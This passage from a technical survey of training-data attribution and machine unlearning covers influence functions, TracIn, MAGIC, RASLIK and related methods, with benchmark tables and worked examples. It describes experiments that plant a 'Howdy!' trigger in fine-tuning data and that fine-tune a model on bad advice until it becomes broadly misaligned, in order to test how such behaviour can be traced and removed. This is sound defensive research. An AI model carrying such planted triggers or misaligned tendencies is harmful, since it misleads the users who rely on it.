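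Hammoudeh and Lowd also describe a 2022 analysis by Bae and others, which concluded that influence functions estimate the effect of continuing training from the final weights without the example, while keeping the model's predictions close to what they were. This differs from the effect of leave-one-out retraining. The analysis found that influence functions estimated the effect of continued training accurately. An unlearning run also starts from the trained weights, so such estimates might predict the run better than they predict the retrained reference.

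For a large model, even storing $H$ is impractical. GPT-2 has about 124 million weights, so its Hessian has about 15 quadrillion entries. EK-FAC, a common approximation, treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of the Hessian from much smaller matrices.

### Unrolling the training run

Unrolling methods do not assume that training reached a minimum. They attach a multiplier, normally 1, to each example's loss and treat the training run as one formula that turns these multipliers into final weights. They then apply the chain rule backwards from the last step to the first to find the rate at which the query's final loss changes with each multiplier. Setting a multiplier to 0 removes the example, so this rate predicts the leave-one-out effect, including how later steps amplify or dampen it. MAGIC calculates the rate exactly, which requires the model's state at every training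 step. The Bergson library saves disk space by storing only some of these states and recomputing the others. SOURCE needs fewer resources but is less exact, because it divides the run into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each one.

HyDRA, an unrolling method from 2021 that Hammoudeh and Lowd describe, has a fast version that ignores curvature. Without weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, this version computes the same sum as TracIn, except that it uses the query's gradient at the end of training instead of at each step.

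Even an exact rate describes the effect of only a small change to one multiplier. With two copies of A, removing both would raise the loss by 1.5, but the rate for each copy is zero, so adding the rates predicts no change. Quirke and colleagues state that the methods in Bergson assume a group's effect is roughly the sum of its members' leave-one-out effects.

### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests this assumption by retraining. A researcher draws random subsets $S_1, \ldots, S_m$ of the training data and trains a model on each, with final weights $w_{S_j}$. For an influence score $s$ and a query $q$, the LDS is the rank correlation

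$$\text{LDS}(q) = \rho\left(\Big\{\sum_{z \in S_j} s(z, q)\Big\}_{j=1}^{m},\; \big\{-\ell(w_{S_j}, q)\big\}_{j=1}^{m}\right).$$

The minus sign is there because subsets with high total scores should give a low loss. An LDS of 1 means the scores rank all the subsets correctly, and 0 means they do no better than chance. With three subsets, ranking the best one correctly but swapping the other two gives 0.5.

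Quirke and colleagues compared four methods in a retraining test, and MAGIC far outperformed TrackStar. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times and averaged the results over 50 test passages.

| Method | What it uses | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every training step | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few segments of training | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | Final weights, with approximate curvature | 0.257 |
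| TrackStar | Final weights, with compressed and normalised gradients | 0.184 |

The methods that follow the training run most closely did best. MAGIC's score means that adding up the effects of individual examples predicted the order of the 400 models almost perfectly. The gap between its score and the others shows how much accuracy is lost by using methods that need less compute. TrackStar compressed the gradients for each module (a part of the network, such as one weight matrix) to 1,024 numbers, while EK-FAC used no compression.

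The table has no row for plain TracIn, so it does not show how well TracIn predicts the effect of removing examples. A sum over many checkpoints could do better or worse than TrackStar.

Random subsets also differ from a forget set, which tends to contain related examples, such as ten copies of a verse. If each subset contains 70% of the data, the chance that it leaves out all ten copies is $0.3^{10}$, or about 1 in 170,000, so all 400 models probably trained on at least one copy. The LDS can therefore be high even when the scores would fail completely on the ten copies together.

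### Noise between training runs

Suppose the loss on a query varies between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, and removing one document changes the average loss by 0.001. A researcher would need about 5,000 training runs with the document and 5,000 without it to reduce the standard error of the measured difference to 0.001, the size of the effect. Halving the error again would take four times as many runs.

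Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a design by Feldman and Zhang that needs fewer training runs. It trains many models on random subsets of the data, then compares the average loss of the models trained with a given example to that of the models trained without it. Every model therefore contributes to the estimate for every example. For CIFAR-10, 4,000 models covered all 50,000 training examples. The method estimates an example's average effect over many runs, whereas TracIn describes one run.

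Fixing the seed removes the noise, and Bergson's training code is deterministic partly for this reason. However, a result from a single seed may not carry over to other runs. Paulo and colleagues trained the same model with different seeds and found rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between the influence scores for the same examples. Rankings from two seeds are therefore broadly similar, but their exact order is not reliable. Averaging scores over several runs can help, if the developer has the resources to train the model more than once.

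### Doubts about influence functions on language models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded that influence functions mostly do not work on these models. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on mixtures of data and tested whether influence scores could identify the examples responsible for an output. They compared two approximate influence functions with the plain gradient product and with RepSim, which compares the models' internal activations instead of using gradients.

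In one test, the fine-tuning data had 20 harmful examples and 230 harmless ones, and the query was a harmful answer. For Llama-2-7B, the gradient product ranked a harmful example first 0.1% of the time, and the influence functions did so at most 7.3% of the time. Picking at random would have given 8%, and RepSim reached 97.7%. For an answer about insider trading, one influence function pointed to advice on recycling paper. The influence methods did much better when half of the data was harmful, and also on a set of arithmetic problems.

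These results show that the scores can fail badly at finding examples of the expected kind. They are weaker evidence about removal, because Li and colleagues mostly counted a method as correct if it returned an example from the same category as the query. They also retrained models on the examples each method selected, and RepSim's selections gave better models on two of three datasets. But this tests which examples are useful to train on, not what happens when they are removed.

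They offer three explanations. One is that damping can overwhelm the approximate Hessian, so that its inverse is close to a multiple of the identity matrix and the influence function reduces to a gradient product. This fits their finding that methods with and without a Hessian gave similar results. Another is that it is hard to tell when a fine-tuned model has converged, and the scores fluctuated during training.

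The third explanation is that changes in weights do not track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data moved the weights about as far as fine-tuning on harmful data did (0.13), but only the harmful data made the model comply with most harmful requests. This argument is less convincing because an influence function multiplies the weight change by the query's gradient, so two changes of equal length can have very different predicted effects if they point in different directions.

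### Filtering the data behind emergent misalignment

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* tests removal directly, on a behaviour that a keyword search could not trace. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which it gave harmful answers to questions on other subjects. They counted an answer as misaligned if the judge model rated it below 3 on a 0–9 scale. More than 95% of the answers were aligned before fine-tuning, but about 45% were misaligned afterwards.

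They scored each training example in two ways, with the gradient cosine and with an influence function based on EK-FAC. Both used compressed gradients of the LoRA adapter at the last checkpoint. They then removed part of the data and retrained the model 12 times for each condition, combining four random initialisations with three orderings of the data. For comparison, they also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text. These are the results of removing 20% of the data, with EK-FAC as the influence score:

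| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Chosen at random | Almost unchanged |
| Highest influence | About 40% |
| Lowest influence | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

The scores carry causal information, since removing equal amounts of data from opposite ends of the ranking had opposite effects. The gradient cosine did almost as well as EK-FAC, and the pattern held for bad advice about cars and education. Ranking by length or by training loss predicted little or nothing. Repeating some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant made almost no difference, so the result was not a side effect of shorter training.

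However, removing a fifth of the data, more than 1,000 examples, prevented only about a ninth of the misaligned answers. The model learned much the same behaviour from the remaining examples, just as the two-weight model did from the second copy of A. A developer who used the top 20% as a forget set would still have a badly misaligned model, even after perfect unlearning.

Paulo and colleagues confirmed this by training on selected examples alone. A model trained on only the lowest-scoring 20% still became misaligned. Training on 5% of the data gave misalignment rates from 20% to 60%, depending on which examples they chose. When they repeated the data to keep the number of training steps constant, the top 1% produced most of the effect and the bottom 1% produced almost none.

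They also divided the ranking into ten equal groups and trained a model on each. The model trained on the highest-scoring group had a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points above that of a model trained on a random tenth of the data, and the model trained on the lowest-scoring group had a rate about 20 points below. The rate changed fairly steadily in between, which suggests that the scores are informative throughout the ranking, not only at its ends. Part of the difference may come from how well the model learned the original task, since training on the lowest-scoring 20% also reduced the rate of bad advice on the training topic from about 95% to just under 80%.

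It is unclear why some examples were more influential than others. One high-scoring example advised a would-be copywriter to rely solely on a spellchecker. A low-scoring one recommended a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience who had asked for advanced training. High-scoring advice tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but selecting examples by these qualities changed the misalignment rate less than selecting them by influence.

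Another experiment shows that finding bad data is a different task from predicting the effect of removing it. Half the training data was good advice and half was bad. WildGuard had a 99.98% chance of ranking a random piece of bad advice above a random piece of good advice, compared with 91.71% for EK-FAC. Yet removing the top 20% ranked by EK-FAC left slightly less misalignment than removing the top 20% ranked by WildGuard. EK-FAC removed fewer bad examples, but those examples contributed more to the misalignment.

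### Whether a ranking transfers to another model

A developer might want to compute scores on a small model and use them to filter the data for a large one. Paulo and colleagues repeated their experiment with ten models from the Qwen and Llama families. All ten became misaligned, and removing a model's own highest-scoring examples always left it less misaligned than removing its lowest-scoring ones.

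The models' rankings agreed only in part. On the car advice, most pairs of models had rank correlations between 0.3 and 0.6, but on the other two datasets some pairs had negative correlations. When the researchers filtered OLMo's data using another model's scores, the gap between removing the top and bottom examples was usually smaller than with OLMo's own scores. Rankings did not consistently transfer better between models from the same family, and transfer between two models could work well in one direction but poorly in the other.

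The best forget set therefore depends on the model as well as the data. Scores from another model are still better than no scores, but a developer who relies on them will probably miss some of the examples that most affect the behaviour.

### Removing individual tokens

Quirke and colleagues tested removing individual tokens rather than whole examples. They fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion weights, whose developers had strictly filtered hazardous biology out of its training data, on a mixture that put some of this knowledge back. They scored every token in the mixture by its effect on the model's loss on a biosecurity test, then retrained without the top 10%. The loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed 10% of the tokens at random.

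This effect, relative to random removal, is much stronger than the effect of filtering career advice. But the scores came from MAGIC, so the result supports exact unrolling and not the gradient cosine or TracIn. Retraining a model with 7 billion weights was practical because the run was a short fine-tune of an adapter. The experiment measured the loss, and a reader can't tell from a rise of 0.062 how many questions the model could no longer answer.

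### Measuring influence by unlearning

Unlearning can itself serve as a cheap substitute for retraining. In UnTrac, a method by Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, a researcher runs gradient ascent on one training dataset and measures how much the loss on the queries rises. If $w_0$ are the trained weights and $w_T$ the weights after $T$ steps of ascent on a dataset $D$, the influence of $D$ on a set of queries $Q$ is

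$$\text{UnTrac}(D, Q) = \sum_{q \in Q} \big[\ell(w_T, q) - \ell(w_0, q)\big].$$

To first order, this is a sum of gradient dot products, as in TracIn, but along the path of the unlearning run instead of the training run. With a single step of plain gradient ascent on the whole dataset, it is approximately the learning rate times the gradient dot product at the final checkpoint.

UnTrac needs a separate unlearning run for every training dataset. A variant called UnTrac-Inv needs only one run, because it unlearns the queries and measures how much the loss rises on each training dataset. The two methods agree when the steps are few and the batches large, because both then approximate the dot product between the query and training gradients.

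Isonuma and Titov compared both methods with real removal. They trained a language model with 125 million weights on eight datasets, then retrained it without each dataset in turn, keeping the number of training steps the same. The queries were toxic statements, sentences with gender stereotypes and false answers to questions. The comparison also included TracIn with several checkpoints, so it provides the direct test of TracIn that the GPT-2 table lacks. The figures are correlations with the measured effects:

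| Method | Toxic, equal datasets | Biased, equal | False, equal | Toxic, unequal datasets | Biased, unequal | False, unequal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnTrac | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| UnTrac-Inv | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| TracIn | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.59 | −0.19 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Final-checkpoint dot product | −0.12 | 0.42 | 0.16 | −0.25 | 0.45 | −0.52 |

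TracIn beat UnTrac on false answers when the datasets were the same size, but was otherwise worse, and it predicted almost nothing when the sizes differed. These results are discouraging for TracIn, but the evidence is thin. There were only eight datasets, so one or two could change a correlation a great deal. Isonuma and Titov also tuned their own methods on the toxic statements, which biases those columns towards UnTrac.

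The results depend heavily on the settings. On toxic statements, UnTrac's correlation was 0.42 when the ascent used Adam and −0.15 when it used plain gradient steps. UnTrac-Inv was also sensitive to the batch size and the number of steps. Without any retraining to compare against, a developer could not tell from the scores that the settings were wrong.

*GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. It starts from the full model, unlearns one group of training images at a time, such as a class of objects or an artistic style, and then measures how much less probable a given generated image has become, using a standard lower bound on the log probability. The unlearning step does not use gradient ascent. For classes of objects, it trains the model to turn noisy versions of the forgotten images into similar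 images from the retained data, which is closer to what a model that had never seen the group would do.

The test of GUDA on CIFAR-10 used ten further models, each trained from scratch without one of the ten classes. GUDA identified the same most influential class as this retraining for 72.7% of 2,048 generated images, compared with 71.6% for the best gradient-based method and 66.2% for comparing the images' visual similarity. GUDA took about 2 hours, whereas retraining took about 208. GUDA's agreement with retraining on the full ranking of classes was much weaker, with a rank correlation of 0.265. Its advantage was clearer on artistic styles, where it identified the most influential of 16 styles 45.6% of the time, compared with 33.8% for visual similarity.

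The accuracy of such a measurement depends on the unlearning method. When Murata and colleagues replaced GUDA's forgetting step with one from an earlier method, agreement on the most influential class fell from 72.7% to 61.9%. If an unlearning method fails to remove a group's effect, the group's measured influence will be too low, so a developer cannot use that score as independent evidence that the same method works.

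## Choosing the forget set from an unwanted output

A developer who starts with an unwanted output can use influence scores to build a forget set. They compute the gradient of the loss on that output, score every training example against it, and put the strongest proponents, the examples with the highest positive scores, in the forget set. They then choose a retain set from the remaining data and run an unlearning method on both sets. The scores only give a ranking, so the developer still has to decide how many proponents to include and which other examples to put in the retain set.

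### RASLIK

Liu and colleagues propose RASLIK, a search method that finds both the forget set and the retain set with one query. It ranks the training examples by the cosine similarity between their gradients and the query's, then takes the top of the ranking as the forget set and the bottom as the retain set. To find the examples at the bottom, called opponents, it only has to negate the query's gradient and search the same stored gradients again.

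RASLIK compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers by random projection. For one of the models tested, this made the LoRA adapter's gradients 40 times shorter. RASLIK took 42 seconds to search about 52,000 examples for one query, compared with 6,480 seconds using uncompressed gradients and 8 seconds for a keyword search.

The simplest unlearning method they used takes ascent steps on the forget set $F$ and descent steps on the retain set $R$. Let $\bar g_F$ and $\bar g_R$ be the average gradients of the two sets. One combined step changes the query's loss by about

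$$\eta\,\big(\bar g_F - \bar g_R\big)\cdot \nabla\ell(w, q).$$

If $R$ consists of opponents, $\bar g_R \cdot \nabla\ell(w,q)$ is negative, so subtracting it adds to the rise in the query's loss. Suppose the forget set's dot product with the query's gradient is 2. With a retain set of opponents whose dot product is −1, the loss rises by $3\eta$. It would rise by $2\eta$ with an unrelated retain set, and by $\eta$ with one whose dot product is 1. In RASLIK, the retain set therefore also contributes to forgetting.

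### The experiments

Liu and colleagues planted the data to be forgotten, so they knew which examples belonged in the forget set. In the trigger task, they added 5,000 examples to Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 instructions with answers. Each planted instruction began with "Howdy!" and had a science-fiction answer. In the invented-world task, they mixed 2,000 questions and answers about a fictional world with 20,000 Alpaca instructions. They fine-tuned two open language models, OLMo-2 7B and Pythia 2.8B, on each dataset and then unlearned the planted data.

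They compared RASLIK with random selection, the keyword search BM25, a search by text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), and the true labels. They also ran the comparison on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, mixing 4,000 of its examples with 22,000 Alpaca instructions.

The forget rate is the word overlap between the unlearned model's answers to target questions and reference answers from a model that had not undergone unlearning. The retain rate is the same overlap for ordinary questions. A good result has a low forget rate and a high retain rate. For the trigger task, they also trained a classifier to estimate the probability that an answer was not science fiction. These are some of the results for combined ascent and descent, with the forget rate before the retain rate:

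| Selection | Trigger, OLMo | Not science fiction | Invented world, OLMo | Invented world, Pythia | TOFU, OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.57 / 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.17 / 0.26 | 0.44 / 0.51 | 0.79 / 0.86 |
| Keyword search | 0.28 / 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.19 / 0.26 | 0.42 / 0.48 | 0.83 / 0.81 |
| Embeddings | 0.24 / 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.19 / 0.28 | 0.42 / 0.49 | 0.54 / 0.76 |
| True labels | 0.24 / 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.20 / 0.30 | 0.08 / 0.47 | 0.42 / 0.76 |
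| RASLIK | 0.27 / 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.18 / 0.27 | 0.10 / 0.48 | 0.49 / 0.78 |

On the trigger task, unlearning the examples RASLIK selected removed the science fiction about as well as unlearning those chosen by the true labels, and it preserved more of the model's ordinary answers. Random selection left the behaviour almost intact, as expected, since only about 9% of a random forget set would be planted examples.

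On the invented-world task, however, random selection did about as well as RASLIK in three of the four combinations of model and unlearning method. For OLMo, every selection in the table gave nearly the same result, including the true labels. The retain rates were all 0.30 or lower, so unlearning also badly damaged the model's ordinary answers. A run that does this much general damage reveals little about the quality of the forget set. With Pythia, which kept more of its ordinary answers, RASLIK and the true labels gave far lower forget rates than the other selections.

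TOFU with OLMo gives a clearer comparison because the retain rates stayed above 0.75. RASLIK's forget rate was much lower than random selection's and not far above the true labels'. Embeddings came close to RASLIK, so using gradients had only a small advantage over simply comparing texts in this test.

Liu and colleagues emphasise that RASLIK was on the Pareto frontier in all eight combinations of the two tasks (trigger and invented-world), two models and two unlearning methods, meaning that no other selection had both a lower forget rate and a higher retain rate. This is a weak standard, because a selection that hardly changes the model can meet it by having the highest retain rate. Random selection met it in five of the eight combinations.

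The experiments also rank selections by a statistical distance from the ideal result. On the invented-world task with Pythia, this distance put random selection ahead of RASLIK, although random selection had a forget rate of 0.44 and RASLIK 0.10. The forget rate can mislead too, because a model that produces nonsense also scores well on it. None of the experiments includes a model retrained without the planted data, so they cannot show how close any result came to the standard for unlearning.

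### Does random noise help?

Liu and colleagues claim that some randomness in the forget set improves unlearning. They tested this on the trigger task with Pythia by replacing part of the true forget set with random ordinary examples, while keeping its size and the retain set fixed. Replacing half of the set lowered the forget rate from 0.084 to 0.079 and raised the retain rate from 0.147 to 0.149. With the other unlearning method, which penalises changes in the model's predictions on the retain set, the same replacement lowered the forget rate from 0.118 to 0.093 but lowered the retain rate from 0.187 to 0.149.

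These differences are too small to support the claim. Liu and colleagues report results for the true labels on this task twice, apparently with the same settings, and the retain rates are 0.207 and 0.147. For random selection, the probability that an answer was not science fiction was 0.22 in one case and 0.45 in the other. Variation between runs therefore seems larger than most of the gains they attribute to noise.

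Their theoretical argument concerns examples close to the forget set's cut-off score. A tiny change in the query can move such an example in or out of the set, and they prove that random projection smooths these jumps under certain assumptions. But in one setup they checked, only 49 examples scored within 0.01 of the cut-off, on a scale from −1 to 1. The forget sets had thousands of members, so swapping some of these 49 could hardly matter. They timed an exact search without random projection but did not report how well its forget set worked, which would have tested their argument directly.

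The replacement experiment provides evidence about incomplete retrieval. When planted examples made up only a quarter of the forget set, the probability of an answer that was not science fiction was still 0.988, compared with 0.995 for the full set. So 1,250 of the 5,000 planted examples were enough to suppress the behaviour. However, the retain rate was only 0.133, so the unlearned model would have been of little use.

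### How complete the forget set must be

Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, found that a small random part of a forget set can work as well as the whole. One of their benchmarks, WMDP, tests hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions. They used RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's internal activations on the forget texts towards random values. With enough training, a random 5% of the forget set lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions about as much as the full set did, and reduced general ability no more than the full set. Even 1% was enough, but it took more than 70 passes through the data instead of the usual one.

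They suggest that a few keywords produce most of the unlearning effect, since keywords taken from the forget set were nearly as effective as the full texts. The smaller sets may also leave a model easier to retrain on the hazardous material. A small forget set could therefore suppress a behaviour without removing the knowledge behind it.

*Confess What You Know* reports the opposite for individual facts. The experiment trained a model on ten facts about each of 20 invented authors from TOFU and put five of each author's ten facts in the forget set. After 60 steps of gradient ascent, the average probability of the correct answer had fallen from 0.995 to 0.312 for the facts in the forget set. It fell only to 0.624 for the other five facts about the same authors, and to 0.658 for facts about other people. Unlearning half the facts about an author therefore damaged the other half only slightly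 more than it damaged facts about other people.

The difference is probably due to what the model had to forget in each experiment. Thousands of articles on biology share vocabulary and ideas, so a sample can represent them all. But an invented author's parents' jobs can't be inferred from the author's birthplace, so each fact needs its own example. The science-fiction trigger resembles the biology case because every planted example trained the model to give the same response.

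A developer who wants to suppress one repeated behaviour can therefore accept a short list that misses many of its sources, as long as most of the examples on the list are real sources. If the aim is to remove a collection of separate facts, the model is likely to retain any that the search misses. These results come from methods that adjust a finished model. If a developer instead retrained the model without 5% of the hazardous articles, it would learn the same knowledge from the other 95%.

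### Opponents as a retain set

The retain set should protect abilities that the ascent steps would otherwise damage. An ascent step on the forget set changes the loss on another example with gradient $g$ by about $\eta\,\bar g_F \cdot g$. If the forget set resembles the query, this change is usually negative for the query's opponents, so the model improves on them and strong opponents need the least protection.

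The examples most at risk are harmless ones whose gradients resemble the forget set's. In the trigger task, these might include ordinary requests for science-fiction stories. RASLIK would never choose them as opponents and might put them in the forget set. A retain set of extreme opponents also leaves out most of the corpus, since most examples have near-zero cosines with the query. It may also overrepresent the answer format that contrasts most with the unwanted output.

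Liu and colleagues tested the use of opponents as the retain set by keeping RASLIK's forget set and replacing the opponents with randomly chosen ordinary examples. On the trigger task with OLMo, this lowered the probability of a non-science-fiction answer from 0.911 to 0.466 and the retain rate from 0.555 to 0.511. With Pythia and the same unlearning method, the replacement made almost no difference. On the invented-world task with OLMo, the random retain set raised the retain rate from 0.272 to 0.299, but also raised the forget rate.

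Opponents can strengthen forgetting, as the formula for the combined step predicts. But these tests are weak evidence that opponents preserve a model's wider abilities, because the retain rate covers only other Alpaca instructions. A safer retain set would combine harmless examples that score highly for the query with a random sample of the corpus, excluding likely proponents. The developer could add some opponents to reinforce the forgetting.

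Niu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *GUARD*, protect the retained data in a different way. They take the average gradient of the retain set and compute its dot product $a_i$ with the gradient of each example in the forget set. A large value means that ascent on the example would do a lot of damage to the retained data. They then give the example the weight

$$\omega_i = |F|\,\frac{e^{-a_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j \in F} e^{-a_j/\tau}},$$

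where $\tau$ controls how much the weights differ. For a forget set of two examples with dot products of 0 and 1, and $\tau = 1$, the weights are about 1.46 and 0.54.

When they unlearned 10% of TOFU by gradient ascent, this weighting raised the word overlap on the retain set from 0.18 to 22.40 out of 100, though the model was still badly damaged. They also applied the weights to negative preference optimisation, a more stable alternative to gradient ascent, and their measure of damage on the retain set fell from 31.69 to 14.32. It fell to 17.78 when they computed the weights from only 20% of the retain set, so a modest sample of ordinary data can provide much of the protection.

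### Where to cut the ranking

In the trigger and invented-world tasks, Liu and colleagues made the forget set the same size as the planted set, 5,000 examples in one and 2,000 in the other. A developer responding to a real complaint does not know how many training examples are behind the behaviour.

For a developer who already has a minimum cosine $\tau^*$ in mind, they recommend raising it slightly to allow for the error of random projection:

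$$\tau_F = \tau^* + z\,\hat\sigma.$$

Here $\hat\sigma$ is the typical error, estimated from a sample, and $z = 1.645$ gives an example exactly at $\tau^*$ about a 5% chance of passing. With 65,536 numbers per gradient, the typical error is about 0.004, so a minimum of 0.100 becomes about 0.106. This adjustment accounts only for compression and doesn't establish which cosine indicates a real contribution to the behaviour. The developer can instead take a fixed percentage of the ranking, which gives sets of a predictable size, but they still have to choose the percentage.

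Adding more examples to the forget set can damage knowledge the model should keep. *Confess What You Know* also tested a forget set with five extra facts per author that the model had never learned. After 60 steps, the probability of the requested facts was 0.292, about the same as without the extra facts, but the probability of facts about other people was 0.412, compared with 0.658 without them. Dot products measured during the run showed that the gradients of the never-learned facts overlapped far more with those of the retain set than the gradients of the requested facts did. A developer using influence scores may risk similar damage by including texts that resemble the unwanted output but taught the model nothing.

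To choose the size of the forget set, a developer can unlearn sets of several sizes, each from a separate copy of the model. The developer can stop enlarging the set when the behaviour no longer weakens but ordinary abilities keep getting worse. The test queries should differ from those used to rank the training examples, or the developer may choose a size that suppresses only the original wording.

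Weighting the examples makes the exact cut-off less important, because borderline examples then have little effect. *RapidUn* (2025) uses influence estimates to set the strength of each example's update to a LoRA adapter. *IMU* (Fan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much removing each example would raise the loss on the forget set as a whole. It gives larger weights to examples with larger estimates and ignores those with negative ones. It needs no retain set, and the paper reports that it preserved 30% more of the model's usefulness on average than unweighted gradient ascent, with the same degree of forgetting. To save computation, *IMU* calculates influence for the last layer only, so the weights may not reflect what the earlier layers learned from an example.

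### Leaving out examples with little influence

Influence scores can also shorten a forget set someone else has specified. In *When unlearning is free*, Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025) argue that developers need not spend computation on unlearning examples that barely affected the model. They rank the whole training set by influence, remove the lowest-ranked examples from both the forget set and the retain set, and run an existing unlearning method on the rest.

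They first checked whether a model must be trained on the low-influence examples to classify them correctly. When they retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier without the lowest-ranked 60% of a forget set, it still classified 97.7% of the removed images correctly, compared with 91.2% when they removed the same number at random. A retrained reference would therefore give much the same answers as the original model on the low-influence images.

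They then tested the top three methods from a 2023 unlearning competition. These are the running times on CIFAR-10 for the winning method:

| Data given to the unlearning method | Time |
|---|---|
| Full forget and retain sets | 60.7 seconds |
| Forget set reduced by 60% | 53.6 seconds |
| Forget set reduced by 60%, retain set by 50% | 29.6 seconds |

The headline saving of about 50% comes mostly from the smaller retain set. Shortening the forget set saved 12%. On Yahoo Answers, a collection of 1.4 million questions, removing the lowest-ranked 7% of the forget set saved about 2%.

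These times don't include computing the influence scores. The slowest method tested, an influence function averaged over test images, took 25,537 seconds for CIFAR-10 on one graphics processor. If each request saves 31 seconds, the developer would need more than 800 requests to recover that time. Recording the length of each example's gradient during training is much faster, and adds almost no computation if the developer plans for it.

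To test whether the shortcut weakened privacy, Kleiman and colleagues used membership inference attacks, which try to tell from a model's outputs whether it trained on a given example. Most attacks on the CIFAR-10 models were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, whether or not the forget set had been shortened. But one attack that combined several features distinguished forgotten images from test images about 96% of the time in both cases. The results support the claim that the shortcut does little additional harm, but they do not show that the full unlearning method removed the data's influence.

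Kleiman and colleagues recommend starting with the lowest-ranked 4% of the training data and increasing the share in steps of 5 to 10 percentage points while monitoring the results. The share they could remove before the results got worse varied between datasets, and was smaller for CIFAR-100, which has fewer images per class.

### Deletion requests and weak examples

The strongest objection to leaving examples out of the forget set is that a deletion request covers a person's data regardless of its influence. Such a request calls for untraining, in the terminology of Triantafillou and colleagues. The request determines the forget set, and a developer has no right to drop records from it because they look unimportant.

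Kleiman and colleagues could reply that skipping an example is harmless if retraining without it would produce the same model. That fits the formal definition of unlearning, but the definition compares distributions of models, while their evidence is mainly accuracy and attack results. Influence scores also depend on the query. A document containing somebody's phone number may have almost no influence on ordinary test questions and still be the only reason the model can recite the number. Self-influence would be more likely to reveal such a document. Whatever the scores show, the developer still has to delete the record from storage and keep it out of future training.

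Another problem is that many weak examples can jointly sustain a behaviour. Suppose 100 strong proponents each lowered the loss on an unwanted output by 0.01, and 10,000 weak ones each lowered it by 0.0005. Together, the strong proponents lowered the loss by 1 and the weak ones by 5. A forget set containing only the strong proponents would cover a sixth of the total reduction, although each scores 20 times as high as any example left out.

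Kleiman and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the case of duplicates. They prove that adding up individual influence estimates works for small groups, with an error of at most a constant times $(|F|/n)^2$ for a group $F$ among $n$ training examples. However, the proof assumes a convex loss, and a group ten times as large has an error bound a hundred times as large.

A developer can check whether a short forget set would be enough by adding up dot-product scores, not cosines, from the top of the ranking downwards. If the total levels off early, a short set may cover most of the behaviour's sources. If it keeps rising through a long tail of small scores, no short set will. Small errors can also add up over millions of examples, so the developer should compare the curve with one for an unrelated query.

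When the sources are spread this widely, the forget set can only be a sample of the behaviour. *RapidUn* warns that a small sample may not cover every form of the behaviour, which can misdirect gradient ascent. Triantafillou and colleagues add that a sample does not determine which behaviour the developer wants to remove. A forget set of bad career advice could represent bad career advice, bad advice in general or all advice about careers. The developer has to specify this separately, with test queries for what the model should forget and for similar things it should keep.

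## Tracing which examples drive an unlearning run

TracIn divides the change in a query's loss among the training steps that caused it. Its derivation works for any sequence of gradient steps, including an unlearning run. A developer can therefore use it to find which forget-set examples contributed most to the forgetting, which ones damaged the model's other abilities, and whether steps on the retain set reversed some of the forgetting.

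### The score for an unlearning step

An ascent step on a forget-set example $z$ raises the loss on a query $q$ by about $\eta\,\nabla\ell(w,q)\cdot\nabla\ell(w,z)$. A descent step on a retain-set example lowers it by the same expression. Let $s_t$ be 1 for an ascent step and −1 for a descent step. An example's share of the rise in the query's loss is then

$$\text{Share}(z,q)=\sum_{t:\,z_t=z} s_t\,\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(w_t,q)\cdot\nabla\ell(w_t,z),$$

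where $w_t$ are the weights before step $t$ of the unlearning run. If a step averages over a batch, each example's term is divided by the batch size. The shares of all the examples add up to roughly the total rise in the query's loss over the run.

The developer needs two sets of queries. The first contains the unwanted outputs, and a large share on these means that an example contributed a lot to the intended forgetting. The second is a sample of outputs that the model should keep producing, and a positive share on these means that the example damaged them. For methods other than plain ascent, the developer replaces $\nabla\ell(w_t,z)$ with the gradient of the loss that the method minimises on $z$ and sets $s_t=-1$.

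### One ascent step on A

The two-weight model finished training with weights $(0.1,-0.1)$ and a query loss of 2. Suppose A is the forget set and the learning rate is still 0.1. A's gradient is $(-0.9,0)$ and the query's is $(-2,-2)$, so one ascent step on A is predicted to raise the query loss by $0.1\times1.8=0.18$. The step moves the weights to $(0.01,-0.1)$, and the model then predicts −0.09 for the query. The query loss becomes 2.184, so the actual rise is 0.184.

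Retraining without A gives a query loss of 2.205, so this one step moves the loss about nine tenths of the way there. A second ascent step on A would raise the loss to 2.396, well above the retrained value, and A's share would keep growing. The shares measure how far each example moved the loss, so they don't show whether it ended up near the retrained value.

A second query, with $x=(1,-1)$ and $y=1$, measures damage to behaviour the model should keep. Its loss before unlearning is 0.32. Suppose the run continues with one descent step on C, which belongs to the retain set.

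| | Ascent on A | Descent on C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted query, predicted rise | 0.180 | 0.188 | 0.368 |
| Unwanted query, true rise | 0.184 | 0.192 | 0.376 |
| Query to keep, predicted rise | 0.072 | −0.080 | −0.008 |
| Query to keep, true rise | 0.076 | −0.076 | 0 |

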